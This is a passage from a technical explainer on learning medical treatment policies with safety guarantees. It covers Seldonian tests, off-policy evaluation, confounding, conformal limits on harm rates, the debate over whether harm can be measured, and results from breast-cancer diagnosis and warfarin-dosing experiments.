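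The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, not the proportion of returned policies that are bad. Suppose nine candidates in ten are worse than the baseline and pass 5 per cent of the time, while the tenth is better and passes half the time. Bad policies then pass in 4.5 per cent of all searches and good ones in 5 per cent. The guarantee holds, yet nearly half of the policies that the hospital adopts are worse than the baseline.

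### Letting the user define the harm

Average reward can hide a harm that matters, because a policy may make up for more cases of dangerously low blood sugar with fewer cases of high blood sugar. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user choose a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable. An algorithm a that receives the data D must satisfy

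$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user has to recognise the harm in past records but need not know what causes it. According to *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's introduction to the method, the algorithm must be free to answer "No Solution Found" because the user may ask for something impossible, or for high confidence with too little data.

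Their medical example adjusts a bolus calculator, which tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. A typical calculator divides the carbohydrates in the meal by one personal setting and the excess blood glucose by another, then adds the results. If the settings are 10 and 20, the dose for a 60-gram meal with glucose 50 mg/dl above target is 60/10 + 50/20 = 8.5 units.

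In a simulation with 200 trials, an ordinary learning algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such settings, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Its guarantee is only approximate because it used the t-test. It compared a short list of candidates on the same records, without separate test data, and used the union bound to divide δ among the candidates and the baseline.

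The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a later simulation with different software, suggests that a reliable answer can take much longer. For one virtual patient and δ = 0.05, the algorithm began to find solutions after about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to find one in all 100 trials. It never broke the safety limit. However, the researchers chose this patient because the simulated glucose levels were relatively stable. They also set the limit using 5,000 simulated days under the old settings, and no real patient could provide nearly 14 years of data beforehand.

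The calculator's settings also varied at random from day to day in those records. Offline learning needs such variation because it can only compare treatments that someone has already received.

### Rarely used treatments and long courses

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) warns that importance-weighted estimates can vary enormously when the old and new policies differ a lot. In our example, the new policy depends on older patients who received drug B. The table shows how many test records the hospital needs to show that the policy beats the baseline, if the observed cure rates match the true ones and δ is 0.05:

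| Share of older patients who received drug B | Their weight | Records needed, t-test | Records needed, concentration inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 840 | 3,400 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,700 | 11,400 |
| 2% | 50 | 6,500 | 27,600 |

With the t-test, each row includes 65 to 85 older patients on drug B. The number of these patients matters far more than the total number of records in the archive.

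A treatment that nobody has received adds nothing to the weighted total. If the total counts cures, this makes the new policy look worse than it is, which is a safe error. If the total counts deaths, the untried treatment looks harmless, so a hospital that wants to limit deaths should count survivors instead.

Long courses of treatment cause the same problem because the weights multiply. Suppose doctors chose between two drugs at random each month, and the new policy has no randomness in its choices. After ten months, about one record in 1,024 matches the new policy every month, so an archive of 10,000 patients has about ten useful records. After 20 months, about one record in a million matches. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) describes this as variance that can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

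One remedy is to weight each outcome only by the ratios for choices made up to that point, since a choice in April cannot affect a result in March. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this does not always reduce the variance. For example, if a drug always raises a patient's score by one point in March and lowers it by one in April, the two changes add up to zero whatever weight they share. If each month gets a different weight, the changes no longer cancel, which adds variance.

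*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) instead compares how common each patient state is under the two policies in each month. This lets the method pool evidence from patients who reached the same state by different routes, and the error grows only polynomially with the number of decisions. But the recorded state must include everything that affects what happens next. If it omits that three antibiotics have already failed for one patient, the method may wrongly treat that patient as equivalent to another with the same test results.

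A simpler approach is to make fewer decisions. The options in the 2017 paper each group several actions into one longer choice. A hospital that picks one of three complete chemotherapy courses needs one ratio per patient instead of twelve, but it can't adjust the treatment along the way.

### When doctors had reasons that nobody wrote down

So far doctors have chosen at random. In practice they notice things that the record omits, and importance weighting can then give a confident wrong answer. Suppose drug B is hard to tolerate, so doctors mostly give it to robust patients, but they do not record how robust a patient is:

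| Patients | Share | Chance of receiving drug B | Cure rate, drug A | Cure rate, drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Frail | 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Drug A is better for everyone. Yet in the records, drug B cured 62 per cent of its patients and drug A only 48 per cent, because most people who took drug B were robust. Half of the patients received drug A and half received drug B, so the hospital gives every drug B record a weight of 2 and estimates that a policy of giving everyone drug B would cure 62 per cent. That policy would actually cure 50 per cent, which is less than the 55 per cent that doctors cure now.

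With 1,000 test records, the t-test's lower bound is 0.57, so the harmful policy passes. More records make it pass more easily. δ doesn't protect against this error, which comes from the weights rather than chance.

If the staff had recorded frailty, the weights would be 1.25 for robust patients on drug B and 5 for frail ones, and the estimate would be the correct 50 per cent. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every record to include the policy that produced it. Randomised trials and websites that choose advertisements by computer can supply this, but ordinary medical records usually cannot.

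A hospital could still get a weaker bound by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden reasons influenced its doctors' choices. If no patient's chance of receiving drug B was above 0.8, every weight is at least 1.25. Cured patients on drug B make up 31 per cent of the records, so giving everyone the drug would cure at least 39 per cent of them. This bound is correct but too low to justify a change, so the algorithm would return "No Solution Found".

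### Pessimism about unfamiliar choices

A learner can avoid poorly supported treatments while it builds a policy, instead of testing the policy once it is finished. Suppose drug A has cured 260 of 400 patients and a new drug three of four, and the margin of uncertainty after n patients is 1/√n. The optimistic learners described earlier would add the margin to each cure rate, which gives 0.70 for drug A and 1.25 for the new drug, and try the new drug. A pessimistic learner subtracts the margin, which gives 0.60 for drug A and 0.25 for the new drug, and stays with drug A. Optimism is useful online because the next outcome corrects a mistake, but an offline learner has only past records to learn from.

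Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, apply this idea to treatments with several stages. Their algorithm first estimates from the records how a patient's condition will change after each possible history and treatment. It then calculates a bound Γ on the error of that prediction and reduces the estimated reward r̂ to

$$\tilde r_k(h,a)=\hat r_k(h,a)-\tilde c_k\,\Gamma_k(h,a),$$

where h is the patient's history up to stage k, a is the treatment, and c̃ sets the strength of the penalty. Finally it searches for the policy with the highest total reward after these reductions. Because it uses the whole history, it does not need a single month's test results to capture everything relevant.

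Many older methods require every treatment to have some chance of appearing for every patient history. POLAR is meant for records with gaps, because its penalty steers the policy away from them. The penalty can also steer the policy away from an excellent treatment that doctors rarely used.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the final policy and the best policy in the class their method searches, which is different from guaranteeing that the final policy beats the baseline. The limit depends on the number of records and stages. The result assumes that Γ covers the true error with probability at least 1 − δ at each stage, so for ten stages and δ = 0.01, the combined confidence is only 90 per cent. They show how to construct Γ for linear models and Gaussian processes, provided the model is of the right kind.

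POLAR always returns a policy, no matter how poor the records are. A cautious hospital could use POLAR to choose a candidate policy and then apply the separate safety test, which works with candidates from any learning method.

But pessimism does not help with unrecorded reasons. In the frailty example, both drugs have plenty of records, so both penalties are small and drug B still looks better.

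### Staying safe between visits

A policy may look safe at every visit even if the patient gets into danger between visits. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses both the treatment and the time of the next visit, with at most K visits. The probability that the patient stays within safe limits throughout must be at least 1 − α.

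The method leaves a margin at each visit for any change that could occur before the next one. If a patient with sepsis has a blood lactate level of 6 mmol/l, the safe limit is 8.5, and lactate can rise by at most 0.5 an hour, the next visit must take place within five hours.

In each interval, the patient may lack the required margin, or an unusually large disturbance may exceed it. The proof therefore allows each of these failures a probability of α/(2K), which is about 1 in 320 for eight visits and α = 0.05. If the hospital knows only the typical (root-mean-square) size of the disturbances, the margin must cover a disturbance 18 times that size. If their distribution has thin tails, like the normal distribution, the margin only needs to cover disturbances up to about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean.

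A further theorem covers learning from a finite number of records. The method reweights past treatment courses, and the weighted share that meets the safety margin at each visit must exceed the target by a small amount. With probability at least 1 − ρ_obj − ρ_con, the learned policy satisfies the safety constraints and comes within a chosen tolerance of the best policy that satisfies them. The two failure probabilities depend on the records and on how the hospital estimates the weights, so the user cannot set them directly, as they can δ. The guarantee also needs many records. Even without reweighting, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a violation at one visit is rarer than 1 in 320 takes about 960 records with no violations.

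The theory assumes that disturbances come from outside and do not depend on the treatment. Wang and colleagues count other medications and clinical complications as disturbances, but a complication caused by the drug would break this assumption. The hospital also needs a valid upper bound on how fast a patient can deteriorate.

Their experiments used a simulator of one patient with sepsis, which they built from intensive-care records. With eight visits, a safety-constrained learner that chose its own visit times kept all 500 simulated courses safe after a threshold time. The same learner with evenly spaced visits kept only 0.6 per cent of courses safe. The difference is so large partly because average lactate was 8.53 with even spacing, right at the safety limit, and 6.23 with flexible timing. Two learners with flexible timing but no safety constraint kept only 26 and 3 per cent of courses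 safe.

These results support the flexible timing more than the finite-sample guarantee, because the learners used a constant safety margin instead of the one in the theorem. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test the harder problem of learning entirely from records.

### Better than the baseline, but how good?

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the offline guarantee, just as a learner that never exploits meets the online one. The offline guarantee also permits very small improvements. In the first example, a policy that cures 58.1 per cent of patients beats the baseline's 58 per cent, although the best policy would cure 65 per cent. RELEAF's guarantee compares each exploitation choice with the best treatment for that patient, whereas the offline guarantee compares averages over all patients and so does not limit how many individuals the new policy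 makes worse off.

Its advantage is that the test comes before the new policy treats anyone. A hospital can get closer to the best policy by adopting an approved policy, collecting new records under it and searching again. In the hill-climbing problem, repeated updates reached a score between 0.7 and 0.86 with 200 attempts in total, compared with about 0.6 when all the attempts came from the original policy. Repeated updates did better because better policies produced more relevant records.

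A policy that gives every older patient drug B will produce no new records of older patients on drug A, so later searches could miss an improvement in drug A. An online learner also misses such improvements when it monitors only the drug in use.

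## Does the best treatment on average protect the individual patient?

Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with a disease would die without treatment. A treatment would save those 60 but kill the other 40, who would have recovered without it. If doctors cannot tell the two groups apart, treatment is the best action for every patient given what they know, because 60 patients survive if everyone is treated and 40 survive if no one is. A learner that treats 10,000 patients has no regret and satisfies the exploitation guarantee, but the treatment kills 4,000 people who would otherwise have lived.

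*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses the same 60/40 split to motivate a method for limiting such harm. The method controls the harm rate, which is the share of people who receive a treatment and do worse than they would have done without it. In this example the harm rate is 40 per cent, but the learner cannot infer this from its data, which show only that survival rises from 40 to 60 per cent. A treatment that saves 20 people in 100 and kills nobody would produce the same rise.

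### Why can't a trial measure the harm rate?

Take a milder case, in which 60 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 50 per cent without it. Write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome without it, where 1 means recovery and 0 means none. Each patient is then one of four kinds. All three of the populations below would produce the same trial results:

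| Kind of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with treatment | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Recovers either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Recovers neither way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The second row is the harm rate if everyone receives the treatment. A trial cannot measure it, because each participant's outcome is observed either with the treatment or without it, but not both. A larger trial would measure the 60 and the 50 per cent more precisely, but it would not show which column is correct.

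Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that data can settle the harm rate of such a change only if, for practically every kind of patient, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. If nobody recovers untreated, for instance, the treatment cannot prevent anyone's recovery. In all other cases the most that data can give is a range. With recovery rates μ₁ with the treatment and μ₀ without it,

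$$\max(0,\ \mu_0-\mu_1)\;\le\;\Pr\big(Y(1)=0,\,Y(0)=1\big)\;\le\;\min(\mu_0,\ 1-\mu_1).$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Anyone the treatment harms would recover without it but not with it. Since 50 per cent recover without it and 40 per cent fail to recover with it, the harm rate is at most 40 per cent. The lower bound is zero here because the treatment raises the recovery rate. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data.

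### Narrowing the range

Information about the patients can help the hospital tighten the bounds on harm, by working them out for each group and then averaging them. In the earlier example, drug A cures 70 per cent of younger patients and 50 per cent of older ones, while drug B cures 40 and 60 per cent. If the hospital moves everyone from drug B to drug A, the overall cure rates are consistent with a harm rate of zero. But the cure rate among older patients falls by ten points, so the change must harm at least a tenth of them, or 5 per cent of all patients. The upper limit on the harm rate stays at 40 per cent.

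A test that predicts recovery can lower the upper limit on the share of patients the treatment harms. Suppose half of the patients carry a marker, and they recover 90 per cent of the time with the treatment and 80 per cent without it. The rest recover 30 per cent of the time with it and 20 per cent without it. The overall rates are still 60 and 50 per cent, but the treatment can harm at most 10 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, or 15 per cent of all patients.

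Choosing the right drug for each group does not remove the problem. If younger patients get drug A and older ones drug B, up to 35 per cent of all patients could still go uncured when the other drug would have cured them. Kallus shows that data can never rule out, and can rarely confirm, that the best policy gives every patient the right treatment.

Kallus also applied the bounds to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. Public counselling led to slightly more people finding work within six months than private counselling did. The lower limit on the harm from moving everyone to the public agency was zero when the analysis left out participants' characteristics, but above zero when it included them, even after allowing for sampling error. So some people must do worse after the change, although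 the bounds do not identify them.

### Testing each patient for possible harm

Conformal policy learning uses past records to write a treatment rule with a limit on harm. If π̂(x) is 1 when the rule treats a patient with context x and 0 when it does not, Jin and Egami require that, for the next patient,

$$\Pr\big(Y(1)<Y(0)\ \text{ and }\ \hat\pi(X)=1\big)\;\le\;\alpha ,$$

where the user chooses α. For each patient, the method tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm her, and it recommends treatment only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

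In the simplest case, the records come from a trial that assigned the treatment by coin toss. The hospital uses some of the records to build a model that predicts each patient's chance of recovery with and without treatment. The participants in the remaining records form a comparison group.

Nobody knows which of these participants the treatment would harm, so the method uses a proxy that the hospital can observe. A treated participant who did not recover might have recovered without treatment, and an untreated participant who recovered might not have recovered with it. The method labels both as possibly harmed. Everyone the treatment would harm gets this label, whichever arm of the trial they are in, but so do many people it would not harm.

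Selective calibration reduces false alarms by keeping, for each kind of patient, only the arm in which the "possibly harmed" label is expected to be less common. If 60 per cent of treated participants and 50 per cent of untreated ones recover, the label applies to 40 per cent of the treated and 50 per cent of the untreated, so the method keeps the treated participants. This choice reproduces Kallus's upper bound.

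The method then ranks everyone by predicted benefit relative to possible harm,

$$\frac{\hat\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_0(x)}{\min\big(1-\hat\mu_1(x),\ \hat\mu_0(x)\big)},$$

and computes a p-value for the new patient:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of possibly harmed participants who rank at least as high as she does}}{1+\text{number of participants in the comparison group}} .$$

She receives the treatment if p is at most α and the model predicts that it will improve her chances. Suppose the model does predict an improvement, the comparison group has 999 people, and α is 0.05. If 30 possibly harmed participants rank at least as high as she does, p is 0.031 and she gets the treatment, but if 80 do, p is 0.081 and she does not.

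The method treats people in order from the top of the ranking until the possibly harmed participants it has passed make up 5 per cent of the comparison group. The patient's p-value is therefore not her own probability of being harmed.

### Why does the limit hold?

If the staff knew whom the treatment would harm, they could line up the comparison group and the new patient, with the people it would harm at the front in order of rank and everyone else behind them. The new patient comes from the same population, so she is equally likely to be at any place in the line, and her chance of being in the first 5 per cent is at most 5 per cent.

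If the treatment would harm her, the p-value is at least her place in this line divided by its length. The proxy labels can only add people ahead of her, which makes the p-value larger. If the treatment would harm her, she can therefore receive it only if she is in the first 5 per cent of the line, so the chance that she is both treated and harmed is at most 5 per cent.

The guarantee does not depend on the accuracy of the prediction model. A bad model makes the ranking worse, so fewer people benefit, but the limit still holds. The guarantee holds for trials of any size. If the trial did not split its participants evenly, the hospital can weight the records to correct for the known assignment probabilities. The guarantee does assume that later patients come from the same population as the participants.

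With ordinary treatment records, the hospital has to estimate how likely each patient was to get the treatment, so the guarantee is only approximate. Jin and Egami prove that any excess over α disappears as the number of records grows, if either the model of who got treated or the model of the outcomes is right. Like importance weighting, the proof also requires that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

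### Simulations and a study of conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami tested their method on simulated trials with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 participants and a 10 per cent limit on the harm rate. They arranged the outcomes so that the treatment harmed as many people as the recovery rates allowed. In four kinds of simulated population, including two in which the method lacked some relevant variables, the average harm rate stayed close to 10 per cent. Three other methods had harm rates far above 10 per cent. One had no limit on harm. Another assumes that people who do well with a treatment also tend to do well without it, which the simulations deliberately made false, so this comparison is less informative. When the researchers simulated ordinary records and made both models wrong, their method also exceeded its limit, but only moderately.

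They then applied it to an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a version of ChatGPT. The treatment was a conversation in which the chatbot argued against the theory, and the control group had a neutral conversation. Jin and Egami counted a belief score below 50 afterwards as success. A person was therefore harmed if only the neutral conversation would have brought the score below 50. They set α at 2.5 per cent and evaluated the resulting rules on 667 participants whose data they had held back:

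| Who gets the treatment | Number treated | Most harm the data allow (estimate) | Success rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal rule, most successes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal rule, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| No one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The conformal rules keep most of the benefit and do far better than treating a random 2.5 per cent, which also satisfies the limit. However, it is not clear that they prevented any harm. Jin and Egami write that treating everyone violates the constraint, but the 3.9 per cent figure is an estimate of the highest possible harm rate, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true rate could be zero.

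If the estimates are accurate, the rule with the most successes leaves out 62 people and results in about 13 fewer successes. That net loss already accounts for the people the rule spares from harm, who number at most about ten.

### Harm compared with regret

Jin and Egami's conformal guarantee limits the average rate of harm across future patients. With α = 0.05, it allows an expected 500 people in every 10,000 to come to harm. RELEAF's δ instead limits the chance that a whole run contains even one exploitation step outside the tolerance. The conformal guarantee also averages over the trials the hospital might have run. An unlucky trial can produce a rule that harms more than 5 per cent of patients, and the hospital will keep using it because it has no way of noticing.

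The 5 per cent is a share of all patients, including those whom the rule leaves untreated. A rule that treated one patient in twenty and harmed all of them would meet the limit. A patient who is about to receive the treatment may therefore face a risk of harm greater than α. The rule may also meet the limit overall but exceed it in a particular group of patients, though a hospital can prevent this by building a separate comparison group for each such group.

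The two promises also use different baselines for loss. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 10 to 90 per cent. Withholding it is harmless by Jin and Egami's definition, because the patient is no worse off than without treatment, but RELEAF counts it as a loss of 0.8. Now suppose all patients look alike and recover 60 per cent of the time with treatment and 50 per cent without it. RELEAF should treat them all, although this may harm up to 40 per cent of them.

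### The price of a limit on harm

In this last case, suppose there are 10,000 patients and the hospital sets the harm limit at 5 per cent. Since the treatment might harm 40 per cent of those who take it, the hospital can safely treat only one patient in eight, or 1,250. It gains 125 recoveries instead of the 1,000 it would gain by treating everyone.

If the treatment harms no one, the limit prevents 875 recoveries and protects nobody. If the treatment harms as many people as the data allow, the limit spares 3,500 patients from harm but withholds the treatment from 4,375 whom it would have cured, so the net loss is again 875 recoveries. An online learner under this limit would lose 0.0875 recoveries per patient for as long as it ran. With a tolerance below 0.1, the hospital could not guarantee both promises.

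In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) argue for treating each patient according to the average for people like her, because any rule that decides differently must produce fewer recoveries with the same information. They call the alternative "dangerously misguided" and find it hard to see how it could be ethical.

They also doubt that the harm rate refers to anything real. If recovery depends partly on chance events after the treatment, there may be no fact about whether this patient would have recovered without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that except in extreme circumstances, neither the patient nor the hospital will find out whether the treatment harmed her, so nobody can check afterwards whether a policy stayed within its harm limit.

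The patient's point of view also supports Dawid and Senn. She does not know which kind of patient she is. She can learn only that her chance of recovery is 60 per cent with the treatment and 50 per cent without it, and the harm rate does not change either number.

### First, do no harm

The argument for a limit starts from the view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, express this by giving a weight u_g to each patient whom a treatment saves and a larger weight u_l to each one whom it harms. Leaving aside the cost of the treatment itself, the expected value of treating a patient is

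$$u_g\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)\;-\;(u_l-u_g)\,\Pr(\text{harm}).$$

If benefit and harm have equal weights, the second term disappears and only the average matters. If harm has more weight, the decision also depends on a number that no trial can provide.

Dawid and Senn discuss a treatment that raises recovery from 21 to 49 per cent, but whose harm rate could be anything from 0 to 21 per cent. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) works out when treatment is right if harming one patient counts as much as saving three. The harm rate must then be below 14 per cent, and trial data alone cannot show whether it is. If harm counts at most 2.33 times as much as benefit, treatment is right even at a harm rate of 21 per cent.

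Many doctors would accept some weighting of this kind. But Sarvet and Stensrud, who recommend neither approach, question whether medical ethics requires it. Doctors already treat two therapies as equally acceptable when trials show the same average results, even though some patients might do well only on one and some only on the other. Prescribing either one meets the standard of due care.

Weighting harm more heavily also requires someone to decide which option counts as doing nothing. That may be obvious for surgery, but it is not when comparing two drugs. Whichever drug is chosen as the baseline, limiting harm relative to it makes it harder to switch to the other, even if the data are the same.

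Some harms are worse than the benefits a treatment offers, as when a drug for a mild rash occasionally causes liver failure. A limit on the harm rate is poorly suited to such cases, because Jin and Egami's method allows only two outcomes. The hospital can instead score liver failure far below a persistent rash and maximise the average score, which it can estimate from a trial.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, take a middle position by maximising the average benefit while capping the worst-case harm. Like Jin and Egami, they rank groups by the ratio of benefit to possible harm. In one example, a treatment raises the success rate from 15 to 65 per cent in one group and from 55 to 95 per cent in another. The first group gains more, but the treatment might harm up to 15 per cent of its members, compared with 5 per cent in the second,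 so the second group gets priority. This ranking is most persuasive when the treatment is scarce, because some patients have to wait anyway.

### Asking patients what they would choose

The dispute began with an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. Their *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) argues that ordinary treatment records can reveal things about individuals that a trial alone cannot. In the example, a drug raises survival by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but it saves 49 per cent of men and kills 21 per cent.

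To see how anyone could know this, suppose that 49 per cent of men in a trial survive with the drug and 21 per cent survive without it. Outside the trial, 70 per cent of men choose the drug, and the survival rate is 70 per cent both for them and for the men who refuse it. The men who choose the drug and survive therefore make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of all men. This equals the trial's survival rate with the drug, so the men who would refuse it must all die if they take it. Similarly, the men who refuse the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of all men. This equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so the men who would choose it must all die without it.

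This puts the harm rate at exactly 21 per cent, but it also gives the hospital a better policy than treating all men or none. If the hospital asks each man what he would choose and follows his answer, 70 per cent survive instead of 49. A hospital that cares only about average survival would adopt this policy too. Sarvet and Stensrud gave this reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) and proved that the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if both use the same information.

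The agreement depends on having such a variable, and most hospitals will not find one that separates their patients so cleanly. The calculation also assumes that the men in the trial resemble those outside it, and that men will keep choosing for the same reasons. Those reasons may change once men learn that their answer will decide their treatment.

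## What have medical data and trials with patients shown?

Tekin and van der Schaar tested RELEAF on stored records, so a wrong choice harmed nobody. One of their three datasets was medical. It gives nine measurements per case, such as cell size and shape, of cells that doctors drew from breast lumps with a fine needle. The learner predicted "benign" or "malignant" and received a reward of 1 when it was correct.

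The researchers copied the cases of a public dataset until they had 50,000 and put them in random order. About 69 per cent were benign. The table compares RELEAF with some of its rivals:

| Method | Wrong predictions | Malignant cases missed | True diagnoses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELEAF | 1.88% | 1.93% | 2,630 |
| RELEAF, learning from every case | 1.24% | 1.19% | 50,000 |
| Contextual zooming | 3.15% | 4.24% | 50,000 |
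| Adaboost | 4.60% | 3.82% | 1,500 |
| LinUCB | 10.67% | 7.27% | 50,000 |

Contextual zooming, the best of the other bandit methods, groups similar cases and adjusts the groups as data arrive. LinUCB is an optimistic learner with a linear model. Adaboost combines several classifiers, but here it had only six, each trained on ten cases, so it was a weak baseline.

RELEAF missed about 300 of the 15,500 malignant cases, while contextual zooming missed about 660. RELEAF needed the true diagnosis for only one case in nineteen, which would matter to a hospital where each diagnosis requires an expensive laboratory test.

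However, the error rate seems to leave out the exploration steps. RELEAF ignores past results when it explores, and it treats the two predictions alike, so about half of its 2,630 exploratory predictions should have been wrong. That makes about 1,315 errors, but the published rate of 1.88 per cent would mean only 940 errors in all 50,000 cases. If the published rate covers exploitation alone, the rate for all cases is about 4.4 per cent, which is worse than contextual zooming. Leaving exploration out is reasonable for a diagnosis, because the laboratory supplies the answer and nobody has to act on the learner's guess. An error rate for treatments would need to include exploration, because the patient receives whatever the learner picks.

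Copying the cases also makes the task easier, because a learner can reuse the answer from an identical earlier case. RELEAF might therefore do worse on 50,000 different patients.

### Did the tested version carry the guarantee?

It did not, because of the division by 5,000 mentioned earlier. With the reduced threshold, two actions, nine variables and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.97 on the probability that an average misleads the learner for the last patient. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound provides no guarantee.

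The data also cast doubt on one of the assumptions. RELEAF ran with a limit of one relevant variable per action, but more than one measurement probably mattered for the action "predict benign". The variable RELEAF chose most often for that action accounted for only 27 per cent of exploitation steps, and the top three together for 70 per cent.

The results are therefore evidence that looking for relevant variables can work well with few labels. They do not show how often the guaranteed version of RELEAF would meet its guarantee in a hospital, or how long it would have to explore first.

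### Wrong predictions and worse actions

Tekin and van der Schaar report exploitation errors separately only for their second test, which used network security data. The learner had to predict whether a connection was an attack. After using 398 labels, it was wrong 1.19 per cent of the time overall but only 0.24 per cent in exploitation steps.

LinUCB was wrong 0.27 per cent of the time overall. Tekin and van der Schaar note that RELEAF had a lower error rate in exploitation, which they take as an illustration of their theorem. The comparison gives RELEAF an advantage because it excludes RELEAF's errors while learning but includes LinUCB's. Contextual zooming was wrong 53 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Tekin and van der Schaar attribute this to its sensitivity to the Lipschitz constant, which they had set to 0.5.

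The figures of 0.24 per cent and 1.88 per cent do not measure how often the learner chose a suboptimal action. Suppose nine out of ten lumps with certain measurements are benign. Predicting "benign" is then the best action for such a lump, with an expected reward of 0.9 against 0.1 for "malignant". A learner that always predicts "benign" for these lumps keeps the exploitation promise, although it is wrong in one case out of ten. If it always predicted "malignant" instead, it would break the promise every time, even when the prediction was correct.

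Counting how often a learner breaks its guarantee requires knowing the expected rewards. They are known in a dataset made of copied records, because the share of malignant cases among identical records is the expected reward of predicting "malignant" for them. Nobody knows the expected rewards for real patients.

The difference is larger still when tests have costs. Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra (2020), in *Unsupervised Online Feature Selection for Cost-Sensitive Medical Diagnosis*, treat each set of tests as an action and judge it by its error rate plus its cost. Suppose a blood test costs 0.05 on this scale and leads to a wrong diagnosis for 10 per cent of patients. Adding a biopsy costs another 0.10 and lowers the error rate to 4 per cent. The blood test alone has a loss of 0.15 and the two together have a loss of 0.19, so the blood test alone is the better action even though it leads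 to more wrong diagnoses.

Verma and colleagues study a problem in which the learner never receives the true diagnosis and can only observe how often the biopsy would change the blood test's diagnosis. They show that this can be enough to identify the best set of tests, if every addition to that set costs more than the share of patients whose diagnosis it would change.

### Choosing a dose of warfarin

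Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to internal bleeding. Bad dosing sends nearly 43,000 people a year to emergency departments in the United States. Doctors usually start everyone on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over several weeks.

Bastani and Bayati used this drug to test their learner, which combines forced sampling with the LASSO. Their data, from 21 research groups in nine countries, include the dose that eventually proved right for each of 5,528 patients. The learner chose a low, medium or high starting dose based on 93 variables, including age, weight, other medicines and two genes. Its only feedback after each choice was whether the dose was right.

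A medium dose was right for 54 per cent of patients, so the doctors' rule gives the wrong starting dose to 46 per cent. The learner began to beat it after about 200 patients. The next table shows its choices after 5,000:

| Right dose | Share of patients | Learner chose low | Learner chose medium | Learner chose high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Medium | 54% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
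| High | 13% | 3% | 90% | 7% |

These figures imply that about 35 per cent of patients received a wrong dose, 11 percentage points fewer than under the doctors' rule. Most of the improvement was among patients who needed a low dose. Those who needed a high dose hardly benefited, because the learner gave 90 per cent of them a medium dose, as the doctors would have.

The harm rate can be calculated here, which is rare, because the right dose is known for every patient. About 20 per cent of patients do better than under the doctors' rule. Another 9 per cent do worse because they needed a medium dose and the learner gave them something else. A further 0.7 per cent get a low dose when they need a high one, or the reverse, which never happens under the doctors' rule. Clinicians raised this last risk with Bastani and Bayati, who suggest penalising the learner more heavily for large errors.

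The figure of 200 patients is not very stable. *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) repeated the experiment and put the number for the same algorithm at about 90. The least-squares method of Goldenshluger and Zeevi overtook the doctors after about 220 patients in the repeat, but needed more than 1,500 in the original. Such large differences suggest that the results depend heavily on how the researchers set up each algorithm.

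The experiment also differs from practice in ways that Bastani and Bayati acknowledge. Doctors eventually find the right dose even if they start with the wrong one, so they could learn from every patient without experimenting. Bastani and Bayati chose warfarin because this let them check the learner's choices against the correct dose. They add that forced exploration may be too costly or unethical in medical decisions. Like the other results for linear models, their theorem limits only the expected regret.

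Most medical records do not contain the outcome of the treatment a patient did not get, which can make a learned policy look better than it is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied offline learning to a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent clots. Some learned policies looked better than existing care, but the apparent gains shrank once the researchers adjusted the outcomes for differences between patients. The unadjusted results contained the same error as the frailty example.

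### Suggestions to take a walk

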